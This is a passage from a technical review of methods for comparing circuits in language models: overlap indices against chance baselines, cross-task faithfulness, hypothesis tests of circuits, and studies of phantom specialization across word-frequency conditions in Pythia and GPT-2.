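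The published averages for edge overlap combine entries from different objects, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of object. For node overlap, reporting the core circuit instead of the pruning graph could raise the index several-fold without any change in the model, because core circuits are larger. In models trained on a moderately varied set of prompts, the core circuits contained between 51% and 77% of their possible nodes, depending on the model used to start reinforcement learning. Two random circuits of those sizes would have an index of 0.35 to 0.63. The pruning graphs contained about 25% of their nodes on average at the main loss budget, which gives a chance index of 0.14.

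The object measured also affected which training condition appeared to have the smallest circuits. The condition that started reinforcement learning from a model trained on all nine tasks had the smallest core circuits, while the one that started from a model trained only on the combined tasks had the smallest pruning graphs. Tightening the loss budget from 0.08 to 0.04 also changed which condition had the largest pruning graphs.

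In their July 2026 abstract, Sheng and Fu described the set of selected attention heads as stable. Their revised paper reports instead that the overlap between sets of selected heads depends on how ties are broken, as discussed in the first section. They recommend that researchers state their tie-breaking rule, which graph they report, the pruning threshold, the random baseline and the level at which they compare circuits.

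## Does overlap beyond chance show a shared mechanism?

Overlap beyond chance shows that a discovery method picked the same elements for two tasks more often than the null model predicts. Those elements may still do different things in each task, and circuits with low overlap may still share a mechanism. To test whether the mechanism is shared, researchers have to intervene on the model and measure what each circuit does.

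### Same components, different work

A head that belongs to two circuits may handle different information in each. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an example from Franco and colleagues' study of prompt-specific circuits. In indirect object identification, a name-mover head copies a name to the output. The head kept this role across sentence templates, but the signals inside it were entirely different. Similarly, the top heads for sycophancy and lying in Gemma-3-27B overlapped heavily but wrote in unrelated directions.

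This is probably common when the units are large. Li and Subramani point out that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so two tasks that use different features of one MLP block will still share the block.

### Different edges, same work

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that do the same task with different edges. They learned a mask over the edges of GPT-2 that preserved performance on indirect object identification, then learned a second mask with a penalty for using edges from the first. The two circuits contain 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every prompt.

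Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The observed overlap is twice that, with a p-value below 10⁻⁹ under the uniform null, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Even circuits that an optimiser has pushed apart can therefore pass a test for significant overlap.

Removing a circuit can also wrongly suggest that the model has no other way to do the task. When Chen and colleagues kept only the edges outside the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Yet the second circuit does the task perfectly, and 1,193 of its edges lie outside the first. Either the 96 edges the circuits share are essential, or some of the edges outside both circuits interfere. Running the second circuit without the shared edges would help distinguish these explanations.

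A learned mask shows what a subgraph can do when the rest of the model is switched off, which may not be how the full model does the task. Chen and colleagues believe the alternative circuits are part of the model's normal operation, but their search also found a circuit of only three edges, which makes it more plausible that some masks exploit shortcuts.

### Testing function instead of overlap

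| Test | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Run circuit A on task B, and B on A | Whether each circuit is enough for the other task | A large circuit may work on many tasks |
| Ablate the shared part and measure both tasks | Whether both tasks need it | Every task may need it |
| Compare with random circuits of the same size | Whether size alone explains the result | Random circuits may be too easy to beat |
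| Apply the method to known separate mechanisms | Whether the method can detect a difference | The known case may be much easier |

To run circuit A on task B, the researcher gives the model B's prompts but lets only A's edges carry their normal activations. Every other edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt. If m is the resulting performance, the usual score is

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

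where b is the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ its performance on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

A circuit's measured accuracy depends on which edges stay active. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, including edges that the discovery method rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a set of edges common to several copying circuits both ways. Across models, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 with only the selected edges active, and from 0.51 to 0.99 with all outgoing edges active. Keeping all outgoing edges could therefore make almost any circuit seem to transfer.

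### Cross-task faithfulness in GPT-2 small

Hanna and colleagues (2024) took GPT-2 small's circuits for nine tasks and ran each one on the other tasks' prompts. Overlap predicted cross-task faithfulness well, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges, partly because the extreme cases are easy to predict. Most circuits had little in common and failed on each other's tasks, while three variants of the Greater-Than task had similar circuits that worked on all three.

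Moderate overlap was much less informative. The circuits for naming a word's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, and for naming a capital city's country had a node index of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for two of the Greater-Than variants had a similar index, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

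The category circuit was much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on subject-verb agreement and on a test of gender bias. Its success on the capital task may therefore reflect its size more than a shared mechanism. Running random circuits of the same size, or equally large circuits for unrelated tasks, would show how much size contributes.

Overlap also counts every edge equally, although some matter far more than others. For subject-verb agreement, the edge from the input to the first MLP block is essential. Two circuits of several hundred edges could differ only in that edge and have an index close to 1, even though only one of them would work. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each edge by its importance, which requires studies to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

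### Hypothesis tests of six circuits

Before comparing two circuits, it helps to know whether each is a good account of its own task. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often across prompts.
- **Independence.** After the circuit's removal, the remaining model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. A permutation test checks this.
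- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of edges.

The tests covered four circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand and two synthetic ones. The synthetic circuits came from transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from known programs. They served as positive controls because the correct circuits were known in advance.

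| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, proportion of a symbol | pass | pass | pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring completion | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

A pass in the first two columns means only that the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real failure.

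The minimality results matter most for interpreting overlap. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the Greater-Than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect object identification circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. If two circuits shared only edges like these, their overlap could be statistically significant even though the model needs none of the shared edges for either task.

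They also compared the four discovered circuits with 100 random ones, built from paths from the input to the output. To pass at their settings, a circuit had to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100. The circuits for Greater-Than and indirect object identification passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. So all four are far from random, though most failed the strict tests. The same comparison works across tasks if the researcher runs circuit A and random circuits of its size on task B.

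Removing the circuit gave less reliable results. For Greater-Than and indirect object identification, replacing the activations on the circuit's edges with corrupted ones did more damage than replacing those on all the model's edges. This anomaly disappeared when Shi and colleagues set activations to zero instead, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of ablation.

### High overlap without specificity

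Li and Subramani tested whether removing a task's own circuit hurts that task more than removing another task's circuit. For the five models and six tasks mentioned earlier, they extracted each circuit from 1,000 prompts and tested it on another 200. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from ablating its own circuit, minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

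| Elements of the circuit | Jaccard index between tasks, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | near 0 for almost all pairs | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Addition and the school science questions therefore have overlapping component circuits, and removing one circuit does about as much damage as removing the other. It seems unlikely that such different tasks share an algorithm. A simpler explanation is that both circuits contain MLP blocks that the model needs for almost everything.

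The specificity gap can also be near zero because removing either circuit breaks the model completely. Both drops are then as large as they can be, even if the circuits do different things. To account for general damage, Li and Subramani also removed the same number and type of components, chosen at random from outside the circuit. Removing the real circuits usually did more damage, though not for Boolean logic. In the two Gemma models an exact match is impossible, because the circuits contain most of the 26 MLP blocks and too few remain for the control.

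The neuron results are better evidence of specificity, except that removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. The low overlap between tasks is harder to interpret, because different prompts for the same task also had few neurons in common. Comparing circuits from two separate halves of each task's prompts would show how much of the low overlap is due to the task. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B had a specificity gap similar to that of neurons, at 28.3% of baseline accuracy compared with 29.7%.

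Li and Subramani then split each pair of component circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, using only components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Removing the shared part caused the largest drop in performance on every task except addition. But the shared part was also important for tasks outside the pair, so measuring only the two tasks in the pair would make the evidence for a shared mechanism look stronger than it is. The ablation test therefore needs unrelated tasks as controls.

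The exclusive components were mostly not task-specific either, because removing them usually hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was again an exception. Removing the components exclusive to its circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks. So a model can have task-specific components even when its circuits overlap heavily.

### Rare and common words in Pythia

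Bayat Makou and colleagues studied the opposite problem, in which circuits differ although the task stays the same. In their copying task, the model sees five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again. It must then predict the target. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones.

The conditions were the four frequency bands and the mixed control described in the first section. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. Three runs per condition on each of the five models, with fresh prompts for every run, gave 75 circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one ACDC threshold per model, using the mixed condition so that the threshold would not favour any band.

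| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Within-between gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 (0.023 to 0.042) |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 (0.024 to 0.041) |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 (0.010 to 0.022) |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 (0.003 to 0.023) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 (0.008 to 0.030) |

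Every interval excludes zero, so word frequency seems to affect which edges ACDC keeps, but the effect is small. The circuits had 400 to 3,600 edges, and two circuits from the same condition shared only 8 to 55 more edges than two from different conditions.

The intervals may not be exact. Their widths are close to what they would be if the two averages in each row were independent, but both averages come from the same 15 circuits. This suggests that the bootstrap resampled pairs instead of whole circuits.

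In a power analysis, reliably detecting gaps of this size required two to five runs per condition. With three runs, power was at least 0.89 in four of the five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least five runs for models with a billion parameters or more.

### Do the different edges do different work?

If circuits for rare words contained a special mechanism for rare words, their distinctive edges should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by starting from the core, the edges that appear in all five conditions. They added one condition's specific edges and measured the gain in accuracy on each condition:

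transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the edges' own condition

| Model | Gain, own condition | Average gain, other conditions | Gain from as many random edges | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122 | 0.099 | 0.014 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.028 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 | 0.434 | 0.024 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 | 0.485 | 0.027 | 94% |
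| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.733 | 0.010 | 97% |

The added edges helped other conditions 81% to 97% as much as they helped their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

Some of the added edges may not have been unique to one condition, although the paper describes them that way. In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone had an accuracy of 0.12. Adding the gain of 0.756 gives 0.88, the accuracy of the whole circuit, and the same calculation gives the whole circuit's accuracy in the other four models. But the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition contribute almost nothing, and that edges shared by at least three conditions close nearly all of the gap. The test therefore seems to have added everything outside the core, including edges that several conditions share, and those edges would help more than one condition.

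The main result still holds for whole circuits, whose average accuracy was only one to three percentage points lower on other conditions than on their own. But accuracy depended on the direction of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words got 92% of common-word prompts right, while circuits for common words got 72% of rarer-word prompts right. The rarer-word circuits were larger, so this may be the same size effect as with the category circuit in GPT-2 small. Comparing circuits of equal size would help test this explanation.

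The small advantage on a circuit's own condition may also be real, because the evidence that it is an artefact of the ablation method is weak. In the transfer-efficiency test, the advantage was 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy and significant in every model. It nearly vanished when Bayat Makou and colleagues set the other activations to zero, but zeroing also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which leaves little room for an advantage to appear. When they used average activations instead, the advantage in those three models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, but no longer significant.

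Another test inserted the full model's internal state at the final position from one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output then matched the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not both prompts came from the same frequency band. The swap worked best in late layers, and in three of the five models it worked best in the last layer. By then the state may already contain the answer, so a successful swap provides little evidence about how the model found it.

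### A second task and a blocked test

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement, using nouns of different frequencies. They could match three frequency bands for word length. The test statistic was each circuit's accuracy on its own band minus its average accuracy on the other two.

Circuits from the same run share data, so the permutation test shuffles the three band labels only within each run. The labels can be ordered six ways in each run, which gives 6³ = 216 possible arrangements across three runs. Shuffling within runs was sensible because in Pythia-410M, circuits from different bands in the same run were more alike (0.69) than circuits from the same band in different runs (0.63).

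The accuracy advantage ranged from 0.002 to 0.019. Only Pythia-410M's result was significant after correction for the five models (q = 0.023). Its uncorrected p-value was 1/216, the smallest this test can give. Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%, so the agreement task broadly supports the copying result. However, the finding of larger circuits for rare words did not replicate on the agreement task.

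### A control with two known mechanisms

Finding no functional difference means little unless the method can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After another, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and give a memorised answer for that query.

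Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, removing the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not memorised answers, and removing the later MLP blocks did the reverse. The mechanisms for the two rules therefore depended on different components in these six models, and only these six went through circuit discovery.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different runs | 0.789 | 0.999 of the accuracy on the circuit's own run |
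| Different rules | 0.211 | efficiency of −0.056 |

Circuits for different rules overlapped more than expected by chance, since their index was above the 0.141 expected from circuit size alone. However, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Testing overlap against chance would therefore have suggested a shared mechanism, while the transfer test correctly distinguished the two rules.

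This is good evidence that the method detects complete separation. Word frequency might have a much weaker effect, such as adding a few heads for rare words. In the copying study, the transfer test had 80% power only for advantages of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. Training models whose two rules share some components would be a more demanding control.

### Circuits found under different settings

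The Pythia result seems to conflict with the study of 15,840 specifications in GPT-2 small. *Explanation Multiplicity* describes that study's circuits as "functionally uncorrelated" and presents this as an answer to the idea of phantom specialization. Any two circuits behaved differently 39.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.015, which implies that unrelated circuits would differ about 40.3% of the time.

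| | Pythia study | *Explanation Multiplicity* |
|---|---|---|
| What varied | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | Discovery objective, ablation, corruption, metric, threshold, wording and prompt sample |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Tasks | Copying and subject-verb agreement | Indirect object identification |
| Circuit size | Similar within each model | 10 to 10,000 edges |
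| Measure of function | Accuracy on other conditions | Agreement corrected for chance |

The Pythia circuits also had to do their task, and in the four larger models each recovered at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on its own condition. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and about half had been selected by comprehensiveness, which usually measures the damage from removing a circuit. A circuit can score well on that metric without being able to do the task alone. Many of the disagreements may therefore involve circuits that don't work, and such disagreements are weak evidence about whether working circuits share a mechanism.

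The two measures of function aren't comparable either. The Pythia study reports that pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples, without correcting for chance. Its circuits had average accuracies of 0.88 to 0.96, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were independent. Kappa could therefore be close to zero for the Pythia circuits too, even though nearly all of them do the task well.

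The Pythia study provides good evidence that circuits for rare and common words can largely substitute for each other. Its evidence for the stronger claim, that they use the same computation, is weaker because different computations can produce equal accuracy. A direct comparison would take circuits of equal size from both designs, keep only those that can perform the task alone, and report both transfer and kappa.

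Until then, transfer tests are worth repeating with a second discovery method. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with EAP-IG, whose circuits had an index of only 0.28 to 0.60 with those from ACDC. Circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own condition than on others, with no consistent direction across models and sizes. In models above 160 million parameters, however, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy. EAP-IG circuits up to five times as large give a more useful comparison because they were at least 50% faithful, and their advantages were 0.8 to 4.6 points.
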